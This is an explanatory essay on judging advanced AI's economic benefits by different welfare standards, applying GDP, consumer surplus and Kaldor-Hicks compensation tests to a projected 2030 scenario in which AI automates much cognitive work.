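# Judging the Benefits of Advanced AI: Total Output, Distribution and Welfare

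## The question, and one projected economy to judge

Welfare economics compares states of an economy by how good they are for the people living in them. The comparison is hard when a change helps some people and hurts others. New technology has often done both, since a machine that lets a society produce more can also take away some people's livelihoods. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do this on an unusually large scale. If AI systems come to do a large part of the desk work people do now, the economy as a whole could become much richer while millions of people earn less than they otherwise would have.

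Whether that counts as a benefit to humanity depends partly on facts about the economy and partly on the standard used to judge them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards: adding up total output, checking whether the winners could compensate the losers, giving more weight to gains for the poor, considering the worst off first, and refusing to impose certain kinds of losses on a few people however much everyone else gains. Applying these standards often leads to the same judgment about small changes but can lead to opposite judgments about large ones.

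Aggregate output is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). Nearly all of this output becomes income, either as wages or as returns to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Distribution is the pattern of who gets how much. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, which depends only partly on their income.

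Total output does not show how income is divided, so it can rise while workers earn less. For example, a factory produces output worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owner 40. A new machine raises output to 120 and lets the owner cut the wage bill to 50. Output has risen by a fifth, but the workers' income has fallen by a sixth and the owner's has risen from 40 to 70.

Welfare can diverge from both total output and its distribution. Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote a series of posts on the benefits of AI while working at OpenAI, gives one reason in *AI Benefits Post 1*. Profit-seeking firms follow what customers are willing to pay, and a product for which rich customers pay a great deal may add far less to human happiness than one made for poor customers who can pay little. Market prices, and so GDP, give more weight to the rich customer's purchase. The economist and philosopher Amartya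 Sen gives another reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he held that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same resources. Someone with a physical disability, for example, may need particular goods just to get around, so two people with equal incomes can have very unequal lives.

Many economists and some philosophers accept welfarism, which Bramble's *Welfarism* defines as the view that how individuals are faring fully determines which possible worlds are better than others. A welfarist can still care about distribution, for instance by giving extra weight to the welfare of people who have little of it, but cannot count rights, fairness or the history of an outcome as reasons in themselves. Suppose that two countries end up with the same welfare for every inhabitant, but office workers in the first voted for the change that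 eliminated their jobs, while nobody consulted those in the second. The welfarist must rank the two outcomes as equally good. Critics think that the second country has done something wrong that this ranking leaves out.

### What "benefit humanity" can mean

Organisations that work on AI often say they aim to benefit humanity, but their wordings commit them to different standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference on beneficial AI, contain several of these standards. Principle 14, on shared benefit, reads "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." This standard counts the people who benefit, but it gives no way to compare a large gain for a few people with a small gain for many, and it puts no limit on what the remaining people may lose. Principle 15, on shared prosperity, is about distribution.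 It states that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity", but does not specify how broadly.

*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* includes the objection that sharing prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI, amid enormous wealth. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*, quotes IBM research executive Guruduth Banavar, who wanted to reword principle 15 so that prosperity would be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". Under his wording, someone who had a fair chance at the gains but received none would have no grounds for complaint.

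In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) reports a different worry from the philosopher Patrick Lin. Lin thought that principle 14 assumes an ethics of adding up good and bad results, and that such an ethics could justify severe harm to a small group. The Partnership on AI's *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* opposes "the economic betterment of a few to the detriment of many", but this does not address Lin's case, in which many people benefit at the expense of a few.

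OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so AGI could by definition do most of what people are now paid to do. A large enough total gain would fulfil the mission if "all of humanity" means the species as a whole, but not if it means every human being and even one person is left worse off.

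OpenAI's tax filings once included a more definite standard. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording year by year. In the earliest filings, OpenAI aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole" and to see AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI kept the clause on distribution through each revision until the filing for 2024, which reduced the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino's article is mainly about the word "safely", which OpenAI removed at the same time, but the loss of the distribution clause matters more to the question of who gains. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal.

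Its leaders still write about distribution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists universal prosperity among the company's principles and acknowledges that governments may need to consider new economic models to achieve it. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) plan to accelerate the economy while working to have the gains widely shared, and want everyone to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share". That wording is closer to Banavar's than to a call for even distribution.

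O'Keefe is more explicit about his priorities in *AI Benefits Post 2*, where the foremost aim is to maximise wellbeing. His secondary aims are equality (a fair and broad distribution), autonomy (respect for the choices of the intended beneficiaries), democratisation (decision-makers consulting or deferring to democratic bodies where they can), and modesty about predicting how a plan will affect something as complex as the world economy. He admits that he is not close to knowing how to trade these aims off against each other.

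He also observes that extra income probably adds less to a person's wellbeing the richer they already are, so anyone who wants to maximise wellbeing must already attend to distribution. A reader replied that equality then seems to follow from the first aim and hardly needs to be listed separately. O'Keefe agreed that this was an important justification for equality but doubted that it was the best one. He answered that people value equality for itself, and that organisations that have endorsed the Asilomar principles will lose trust if they do not follow them. Both reasons concern the effects of equality, on people's minds or on an organisation's reputation, so a welfarist could accept them. Someone who thinks an unequal division can be unfair even when it makes nobody feel worse would want a stronger answer.

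### The extreme scenario for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The paper compares each projection with a no-AI path, on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

The model divides the economy into many tasks and workers into two groups. Cognitive workers have management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can affect their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, does work that AI does not directly affect. AI can augment a worker, who then does the task faster, or automate the task, in which case capital does it. When a firm automates a task, the entire wage it paid for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly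 cheaper than the worker.

In the modest scenario, GDP ends 1.6 percent higher than it would without AI, and unemployment barely changes. In the substantial scenario, GDP ends 8.3 percent higher than without AI, cognitive workers' total wages end 4.6 percent lower, and overall unemployment is 4.6 percent. The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI performs about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025, more than doubles productivity on them, automates nine-tenths of that work, and creates no new tasks for people.

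| Start of 2030 | No-AI path | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | baseline | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | baseline | +0.5% |
| Total wages in cognitive occupations | baseline | −31.0% |
| Wage per worker, cognitive occupations | baseline | −11.5% |
| Wage per worker, all other occupations | baseline | +33.6% |
| Total capital income | baseline | +81.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 45.2% |
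| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 11.9% |

Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income is about a quarter smaller in an economy about a third larger (0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60). Nearly all of the extra output therefore goes to owners of capital. Among workers, a large amount of income shifts from cognitive workers to the other group. Cognitive workers hold about a fifth fewer jobs and earn less in each, and these two changes together produce the 31 percent fall.

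Other workers gain because their work complements the work that AI makes cheap. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects go ahead and demand for builders rises. Cognitive workers cannot easily move into other jobs where wages are higher. In the extreme scenario, an unemployed cognitive worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is 4 percent as effective as a search within it, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

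All the losses are measured against the no-AI path. Pay would have grown by about 2 percent a year on that path, so a cognitive worker who keeps a job in the extreme scenario earns substantially less in 2030 than they would have without AI, but only slightly less than they did in mid-2026. The size of the loss therefore depends on which baseline we use to judge it, though the choice makes little difference for people who lose their jobs.

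Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. They find that none of the three can be ruled out today, and that measured effects on the labour market have so far been muted. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and that some doubted occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The extreme scenario is still the useful one for comparing standards of judgement, because in the modest scenario hardly anyone loses enough for different standards to lead to different conclusions.

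The model leaves out several things that affect who would lose. It omits the further job losses that would follow if people who lost their pay spent less, and including these would probably make the losses worse and spread them more widely. All members of a group earn the same wage, so a call-centre agent and a senior manager take the same percentage cut. A cognitive worker who finds a job in the other group earns that group's higher wage at once, with no penalty for starting again, which makes the move look easier than it is. The model also omits rapid progress in robotics. If robots learned to do physical work, the people who gain most from their labour in this scenario would face the same pressure as office workers. It also leaves out policy responses, catastrophic risks and most of the value of using AI at home, which GDP largely ignores.

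Two assumptions in the model matter as much as these omissions. One is how readily the economy adds capital when the return on capital rises. If capital responds much less than the paper assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario ends 21.3 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage falls 9.2 percent below it. If capital is available without limit at the old return, GDP ends 43.3 percent above the path and the average wage rises by 30.1 percent. The other is how fast cognitive wages adjust. If they adjust freely, they fall by 42.2 percent and almost all cognitive workers keep or find a job. If they adjust very slowly, they end 2.8 percent above the path and 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

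### The same economy in index numbers

The standards are easier to compare if total income on the no-AI path is set at 100 and divided among cognitive workers, other workers and capital. The paper does not report this division, but its calibration implies it. Labour receives 60 and capital 40. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers, and everyone in the model earns the same wage before AI, so cognitive workers receive 62.4 percent of the 60, or 37.4, and other workers receive 22.6. The right-hand side of the table applies the extreme scenario's changes to these figures.

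| Income | No AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | 37.4 | 25.8 | −11.6 |
| Other occupations | 22.6 | 34.5 | +11.9 |
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.6 | +32.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 132.9 | +32.9 |

The total is half a point above the paper's GDP figure of 132.4, probably because the model separately tracks an item of about that size, the difference between what cognitive workers add to output and what firms pay them. Otherwise the derived numbers fit what Korinek and colleagues report: other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, the economy's gain is almost three times that loss, and repaying the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP. Anthropic puts GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, so one index point is worth about $335 billion a year and the cognitive workers' loss is about $3.9 trillion.

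The starting figures are partly conventions. The paper uses the customary 60 percent for the US labour share, while Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The equal starting wage is also a simplification. Managers and engineers mostly earn more than cooks and cleaners, so the real loss would fall on a group that is better paid on average, though it also includes many low-paid shop assistants and clerks.

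The rows describe kinds of income, and one person can receive more than one kind. An accountant with a pension fund, for example, belongs in the first row and the third. The model does not specify who owns the capital or how much of it belongs to foreigners. Capital owners must also spend part of their income replacing worn-out equipment. At the paper's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, that takes about 17 of the 40 points without AI and about 27 of the 72.6 with it, so their income after depreciation still roughly doubles.

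Workers also move between the rows. By the paper's figures, about 13 in every 100 members of the labour force leave cognitive employment by 2030. In net terms, about 5 of them move to other occupations, where they count as winners in the model, and about 8 add to unemployment. Another 47 keep cognitive jobs but earn less than they would have without AI. Together, the 8 and the 47 make roughly 55 in every 100 whose income from work is below its no-AI level, even though the economy has grown by a third.

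## Judging AI by total output

The simplest way to judge AI is by whether it makes the economy produce more. An economist measures GDP with AI and subtracts an estimate of what GDP would have been without it. AI is a benefit if the difference is positive, and the benefit grows with the difference. Who receives the extra income doesn't affect the result. By this standard, the extreme scenario for 2030, in which GDP ends almost a third above the no-AI path, is the best of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues projected.

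### What GDP counts, and at which prices

GDP counts only final goods and services, mostly at their market prices. "Final" means that the buyer uses the product instead of working it into something else for sale. When a bakery buys flour and sells bread, statisticians count only the bread, because its price already covers the flour. They add up household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports, which foreigners produced. Statisticians value state schooling and other services without a market price at the cost of providing them. They leave out unpaid work at home.

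Statisticians use prices to add up different products, such as bread and haircuts. To compare two years, they also have to remove inflation, so they calculate real GDP, which values both years' quantities at the same prices. The choice of which year's prices to use makes little difference unless some product has become much cheaper, and AI may have that effect on many products.

Suppose each person in a small country buys $1,000 of output a year, including ten translations at $20 each. AI cuts the price of a translation to $1, each person now buys 29 of them, and the other $800 of output stays the same. Spending per person falls from $1,000 to $829. At the old prices, output grows from $1,000 to $1,380, an increase of 38 percent. At the new prices, it grows from $810 to $829, an increase of about 2 percent. US statisticians take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 19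 percent here. Real GDP can therefore reflect the benefit of a cheaper service, but the measured size of that benefit depends heavily on the convention used to weight old and new prices.

### How AI enters the count

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe how AI contributes to US GDP. Building a data centre and filling it with servers counts as investment. Training a new model does too, because national accounts treat research and development as investment. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign firm that rents computing power in a US data centre adds to exports.

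A business that pays for AI, by contrast, is buying an intermediate input, like the bakery's flour. If a carmaker uses AI to run its production line, this raises GDP only if the carmaker produces more or better cars, or if workers it no longer needs produce something else. This is the productivity effect, and most of the long-run economic hope for AI rests on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, though they think large and persistent effects are likely. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

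AI also creates new goods, which enter GDP when somebody first pays for them. Statisticians can track a new good's price from then on, but they have no earlier price to compare it with. If someone would have paid $100 a month for an AI tutor before any existed and now pays $20, real GDP leaves out their gain of $80 a month.

### The case for output

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Patel in *Satya Nadella* that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for an AI company to declare it had reached AGI. He proposed a different test: "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." For rich countries he seemed content with 5 percent after inflation. He expects the many industries that use AI to be the big winners, with technology companies doing well only as a result, and he thinks faster growth would show that this had happened. Patel pointed out that 10 percent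 growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion of output a year.

Growth is still far below Nadella's figure. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. The extreme scenario would bring one country close to Nadella's figure. If the US economy left the no-AI path in mid-2026 and reached that scenario's GDP by the start of 2030, it would grow by about 10 percent a year. The United States would then pass the test in the same years in which total wages in cognitive occupations fell almost a third below their no-AI level. Growth of 10 percent would show that some people had gained, but not that the gains were as widespread as Nadella hopes.

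Output has advantages as a standard. Statisticians publish it every quarter, using similar methods in most countries. Even the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), which aims to move governments away from relying on GDP, acknowledges that a single figure is easy to communicate and to compare across time and place. Data for several of the indicators the group prefers arrive two to four years late, a long delay if AI changes an economy as fast as the extreme scenario assumes.

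Growth has also gone together with better lives. The expert group credits it with paying for health systems and schools, and with contributing indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. The connection looks weaker in rich countries. The group notes that healthy life expectancy in Northern America stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, although GDP per person had grown strongly. An extra trillion dollars of output may therefore improve health much less in the United States than in a poor country.

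Growth compounds, too. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one that grows by 3 percent doubles in 23. If both start at the same size, the faster one is more than two and a half times as large after a century. The economist Tyler Cowen bases a moral argument on this arithmetic in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks the wellbeing of people in the distant future matters about as much as ours. He argues that a small but lasting rise in the growth rate would therefore outweigh almost anything a one-off redistribution could achieve today, because it would make so many future people much richer. Cowen concludes that societies should maximise sustainable growth and redistribute income only up to the point where doing so stops helping growth.

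Cowen wants to maximise what he calls "Wealth Plus", which is broader than GDP as statisticians now measure it because it also includes leisure, household production and the natural environment. He does not allow anyone to violate basic human rights to increase it.

Much depends on whether AI permanently raises the growth rate or lifts output only once. A one-off gain of 32 percent equals about 14 years of growth at 2 percent. If growth then returned to 2 percent, the economy would stay about a third larger than it would have been without AI. That would be a very large gain, but Cowen's argument depends on a gain that keeps growing relative to output without AI. He also requires growth to be sustainable. If mass unemployment among office workers led to political turmoil that slowed growth for decades, that slowdown would count against AI by his standard.

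Defenders of the output standard also like its neutrality. An economist who adds up GDP does not have to decide whether an accountant's income matters more than an electrician's. But counting every dollar equally is also a judgement about whose gain matters. It implies that a dollar gained by someone with a large share portfolio fully makes up for a dollar lost by a call-centre worker. Many people would reject that if asked directly, so the claim needs a defence.

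### Posner's wealth and Dworkin's book

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued from the 1970s that courts should choose the rules that maximise society's wealth, and that common-law judges had largely been doing so already. By wealth he meant the value of everything people have, measured by what they would pay for it or, if they already own it, what they would accept to give it up. This covers more than GDP, since it includes consumer surplus and things that nobody ever sells. However, a person's wish for something counts only if they can pay for it. Posner saw this as a strength. In a market, people usually have to produce something that others want before they can pay for what they want, so maximising wealth rewards work and honest dealing. Maximising happiness could instead favour someone just because they enjoy things more intensely than everyone else.

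Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, answered with an example. Derek is poor and ill. He owns a book that is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for the book on the small chance that he might read it one day. An official takes the book from Derek without paying him and gives it to Amartya. Society's wealth has risen by a dollar, because the book now belongs to someone who values it at $3 instead of $2.

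Dworkin thinks the extra dollar of wealth from the transfer is no improvement at all, even before considering fairness. In his view, wealth is valuable only for what it does for people, and here it has done harm.

Posner could argue that more wealth usually leads to better lives, even if it does not in Derek's case, and his later defence of the principle relied on an argument of this kind. That is reasonable, but it makes wealth a proxy for better lives, and someone then has to check how well the proxy works. With AI, the answer depends on who gets the extra output and what it does for them, which are questions the output standard was meant to make unnecessary.

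### Value that GDP misses

Even as a proxy, GDP leaves out much of what AI does for its users. Suppose that the price of the translation service in the small country now falls from $20 to zero. Each person would use 30 translations a year if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price.

| Per person, per year | Price $20 | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Translations used | 10 | 30 |
| Spending on translations (counted in GDP) | $200 | $0 |
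| Users' consumer surplus | $50 | $450 |
| Translators' income | $200 | $0 |

At $20, the ten translations are worth $25 each on average, so users gain $5 on each. When translations are free, the 30 are worth $15 each on average, and users keep all of that value. Their surplus rises by $400. Half of this is money that used to go to translators, and the other half is the value of the 20 extra translations. If the free service costs almost nothing to run, people as a whole are $200 better off once the translators' loss is subtracted, yet GDP has fallen by $200.

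If the translators find other paid work and users spend their savings on what the translators now produce, GDP returns to $1,000 per person, although everyone also has 30 free translations. If the translators stay unemployed, GDP stays $200 lower, whether users gain a lot from the free service or hardly anything.

To measure this missing value for AI chatbots, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve. Half of users would accept the median value or less, and the area under the curve up to $500 gives the mean. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve gives the annual consumer surplus.

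In March 2026 users placed a mean value of $124.50 a month on the tools. With about 115 million users aged 18 to 64, that comes to a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Collis earlier put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. The latest estimate, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users kept growing between March and July, but the mean value per user fell slightly.

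By comparison, the companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14 billion, which is roughly the most that consumer subscriptions could have added to US GDP. If the estimates are right, users receive many times more value than GDP records.

The median in March was only about $11 a month, so most of the total comes from a minority of users who value it highly. About 12 percent of users refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. The true mean could be much higher, because the researchers do not count any value above $500. It could also be lower, because people answering a hypothetical question online may not do what they say they would.

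Nearly half of the respondents also use AI at work. Some of them may have refused the money because losing the tools would hurt their performance or their pay. Part of the surplus would then reflect output that GDP already includes, and adding the surplus to GDP would count that output twice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that their study is not a full welfare analysis, since it leaves out effects such as lost expertise and "digital addiction". The surplus also does not subtract wages that workers lose to AI. A translator who uses a chatbot every day could report a high value for it while earning much less because of it.

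### Spending that GDP counts

GDP can also rise because of AI without making most residents much better off. The large AI spending so far has gone into data centres. Fortune (2025) reported an early calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software, only 4 percent of GDP, accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman added that growth would not have been close to zero without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that other sectors might then have made up about half of the lost growth.

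Imports reduce the figure further. When a US company buys $1 million of servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP does not change. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed about 20 percent of growth over the first nine months of 2025.

More recently, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to simulate what would happen with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports. In his simulation, the central bank also raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back housing and other investment. With both effects included, he found that the building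 boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

Furman found that the rise in share prices that came with the boom mattered more, since people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable. He also stresses that the estimate comes from a single model.

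A GDP gain of this kind is weak evidence of how many people are better off. Builders, equipment makers and shareholders gained most directly. Some others probably lost, since Rainey reports that investment in data centres crowded out home building, and residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. GDP also includes profits earned in the country by foreign owners, who may spend the money elsewhere.

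GDP can also overstate AI's benefits because it includes spending to replace equipment that has worn out or become obsolete. New AI chips quickly make older ones less competitive, and a company that replaces its servers every few years adds to GDP each time, even if its computing capacity never grows. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to raise the country's net income much less than its gross income over the long run. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would be a better measure of how much AI adds to the income people can live on.

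Furman's figures imply an annual US GDP of about $34 trillion. Nguyen's $183 billion of consumer surplus is therefore a little over half a percent of GDP, about as much as the total boost Furman attributes to the data centres and the stock market. The two amounts measure different things, and both are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, the consumer benefit from AI that GDP leaves out is so far about as large as the boom's contribution to GDP.

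### Thirty-one indicators instead of one

One response is to measure more than GDP. UN member states asked for a small set of indicators to complement it, and in May 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the expert group on Beyond GDP. In its report, the group warns that judging AI "by its contribution to GDP alone would be myopic", because AI could bring both much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment.

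The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five concern peace, human rights and respect for the planet, including deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen describe current wellbeing, including household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and the share of people who want more work than they have. Six cover equity and inclusion, such as the poverty rate and the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent. The last six track whether a society can sustain its wellbeing, using measures such as its stock of buildings and equipment, its natural resources and how much people trust each other.

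The dashboard would show much of what GDP leaves out in the extreme scenario. Average household income would probably rise, and so would the stock of equipment. Unemployment would be about three times as high as on the no-AI path, and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent would probably grow, since most of the new income goes to owners of capital. Life satisfaction could rise or fall. A government using the dashboard would know which problems to work on.

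The expert group admits that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall, or by how much. It shows clear progress only when nothing important gets worse, and large technological changes rarely meet that condition.

In the other cases, someone has to decide how much each indicator counts before reaching a verdict. The Human Development Index, an older UN measure that combines income, health and education, gives its parts equal weight, which the group calls transparent but essentially arbitrary. Experts could choose the weights instead, but the result would depend on which experts took part. Researchers could also try to infer weights from how people trade income against health or other goods, though reliable estimates exist for only some indicators.

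The group discussed two possible headline figures. One would start from average household income and lower it for countries with high inequality. The other would make further deductions for poor health, pollution and similar problems. The group's members could not agree to recommend either.

GDP has weights as well, so this does not prove that output is the only workable standard, as a defender of GDP might argue. GDP gives full weight to anything people pay for and none to free services, leisure or the way income is divided. Those weights came from accounting conventions designed to measure production, not from a judgement about what makes a society better off.

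## Whether the winners could compensate the losers

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An economist can recognise one without deciding whose gains matter more, and it is hard to see who could object to it. The standard also protects individuals, because one person's gain can't offset another's loss as it can in total output. If a call-centre worker loses her job to AI and nobody fully compensates her, the change is not a Pareto improvement, however much the shareholders gain.

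Large changes almost never meet this standard. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, explained that economic changes move prices, and any price change helps one side of the market and hurts the other. Bet On It's *Everyone Gains* lists people hurt by changes that were good overall, such as craftsmen hurt by the Industrial Revolution and travel agents hurt by the internet. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the losers would include most cognitive workers, but also some people who don't work. A pensioner who spends much of her money on home care would pay more for it, because wages outside cognitive work end up a third higher than they would have been without AI.

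Undoing the change wouldn't be a Pareto improvement either, because electricians and owners of capital would be worse off. The standard therefore can't be used to rank the two economies. A government that made only Pareto improvements would change almost nothing.

### Possible repayment

By the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks likened the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could ignore the readings and substitute his own opinion of what is good for society, or he could average them, but Hicks saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another. He preferred Nicholas Kaldor's way of avoiding the problem, published a few months earlier.

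Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846. These laws had kept grain expensive, so repeal hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes Kaldor's argument. He thought an economist could recommend repeal by showing that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should be compensated. Hicks adopted the same test.

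To apply the compensation test, an economist first finds each person's compensating variation, the payment that would leave them exactly as well off after the change as before. This is the most a winner could give up without becoming worse off, or the least a loser would have to receive to avoid becoming worse off. The economist then subtracts the losers' total from the winners' total and checks whether the result is positive.

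Suppose a law office replaces its clerk with an AI system. The clerk loses $40,000 a year in pay. She saves $1,000 because legal services become cheaper, but she would want $6,000 for the loss of work she enjoyed, so she needs $45,000 to be as well off as before. The owner could give up $50,000, and the clients a total of $20,000, and be no worse off than before. Their gains exceed the clerk's loss by $50,000 + $20,000 − $45,000 = $25,000, so the change passes the test even if nobody compensates her.

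Dworkin's example of the book also passes, because Amartya could repay Derek and still be a dollar ahead. The official who takes the book from Derek without paying him has therefore made an improvement by this test, as he did by Posner's.

The compensation test resembles Posner's standard because in some cases it depends only on total income. If people care only about what they can buy, and there is only one good or relative prices stay the same, the sum of the compensating variations equals the change in total income, so any change that raises output passes the test. Even then, the test is more informative than a GDP figure, because the person applying it has to find out who loses and how much.

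### When the test approves both a change and its undoing

The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can give contradictory results when there are several goods. Suppose Adam and Eve live on bread and wine. Adam values a loaf twice as much as a bottle, so a loaf is worth 2 points to him and a bottle 1. Eve's tastes are the reverse. The points are used only to rank each person's own situations, not to compare Adam with Eve.

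| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Economy X | 2 loaves, 3 bottles (7 points) | 1 bottle (2 points) |
| Economy Y | 1 loaf (2 points) | 3 loaves, 2 bottles (7 points) |
| Y, if Eve gave Adam 3 loaves | 4 loaves (8 points) | 2 bottles (4 points) |
| X, if Adam gave Eve 3 bottles | 2 loaves (4 points) | 4 bottles (8 points) |

Moving from X to Y helps Eve and hurts Adam. But in Y, Eve could give Adam her three loaves, which would leave both better off than they were in X, so the move passes the test. If they move to Y without any repayment, going back to X would help Adam and hurt Eve. But in X, Adam could give Eve his three bottles, which would leave both better off than in Y, so going back also passes.

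This happens because each economy produces what its poorer member likes. Economy X makes a lot of wine, which Eve likes, but Adam has most of it. Economy Y makes a lot of bread, which Adam likes, but Eve has most of it. In each economy, the richer member could therefore compensate the poorer one by handing over some of that good, but this compensation is only hypothetical.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and reversing it would fail the same test. Paul Samuelson thought this was still too weak, because the result depends partly on how goods happen to be divided at the moment. In 1950 he proposed a stricter condition, that for every possible division of the old economy's goods, some division of the new economy's goods must be better for everyone.

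In 1974, Robin Boadway found another problem with adding up dollar amounts. If an economy produces the same goods as before but divides them differently among people, and prices change as a result, the compensating variations will usually add up to a positive number. They will usually do so again if the division changes back. People switch to whatever has become cheaper, so they can regain their old standard of living for less than their old basket of goods would now cost. These savings appear as a gain to society, even though the economy produces no more than before. Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* concludes that dollar values can't stand in for goods unless the dollars actually change hands.

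Other economists think that reversals matter little in practice. In *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) argue that when a change affects what an economy can produce, a reversal can occur only if the new economy can produce more of some things but less of others. They also claimed that reversals otherwise occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer, but they later corrected that claim in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*.

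Their first point is fairly reassuring about AI, because AI mostly adds new ways of producing things and leaves the old ones available. In the model behind the extreme scenario, a reversal cannot arise because every task contributes to a single final good. Real economies produce many final goods. If AI made software almost free while care and housing became more expensive, the value of any possible compensation would depend on which of these the losers needed.

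### Repayment that nobody makes

The more common objection is that possible repayment does nothing for the people who lose. If the winners do repay the losers, the change becomes a Pareto improvement, and the weaker test is unnecessary. If they don't, the clerk is still $45,000 worse off, even though the owner and the clients could have repaid her. The test's appeal comes from the Pareto standard, which is attractive because nobody loses, yet the test approves changes that leave some people worse off.

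Hicks knew that compensation was rare. Economic progress, he wrote, had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider each reform alongside a plan to compensate the losers, but he did not think that society always owed them compensation. In a footnote he discussed the "hard-boiled" view that people should have allowed for the risk of such losses, and thought it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. That view is less convincing for AI, because someone who began training as an accountant in 2015 could hardly have allowed for a technology that might take over half the tasks in cognitive work by 2030.

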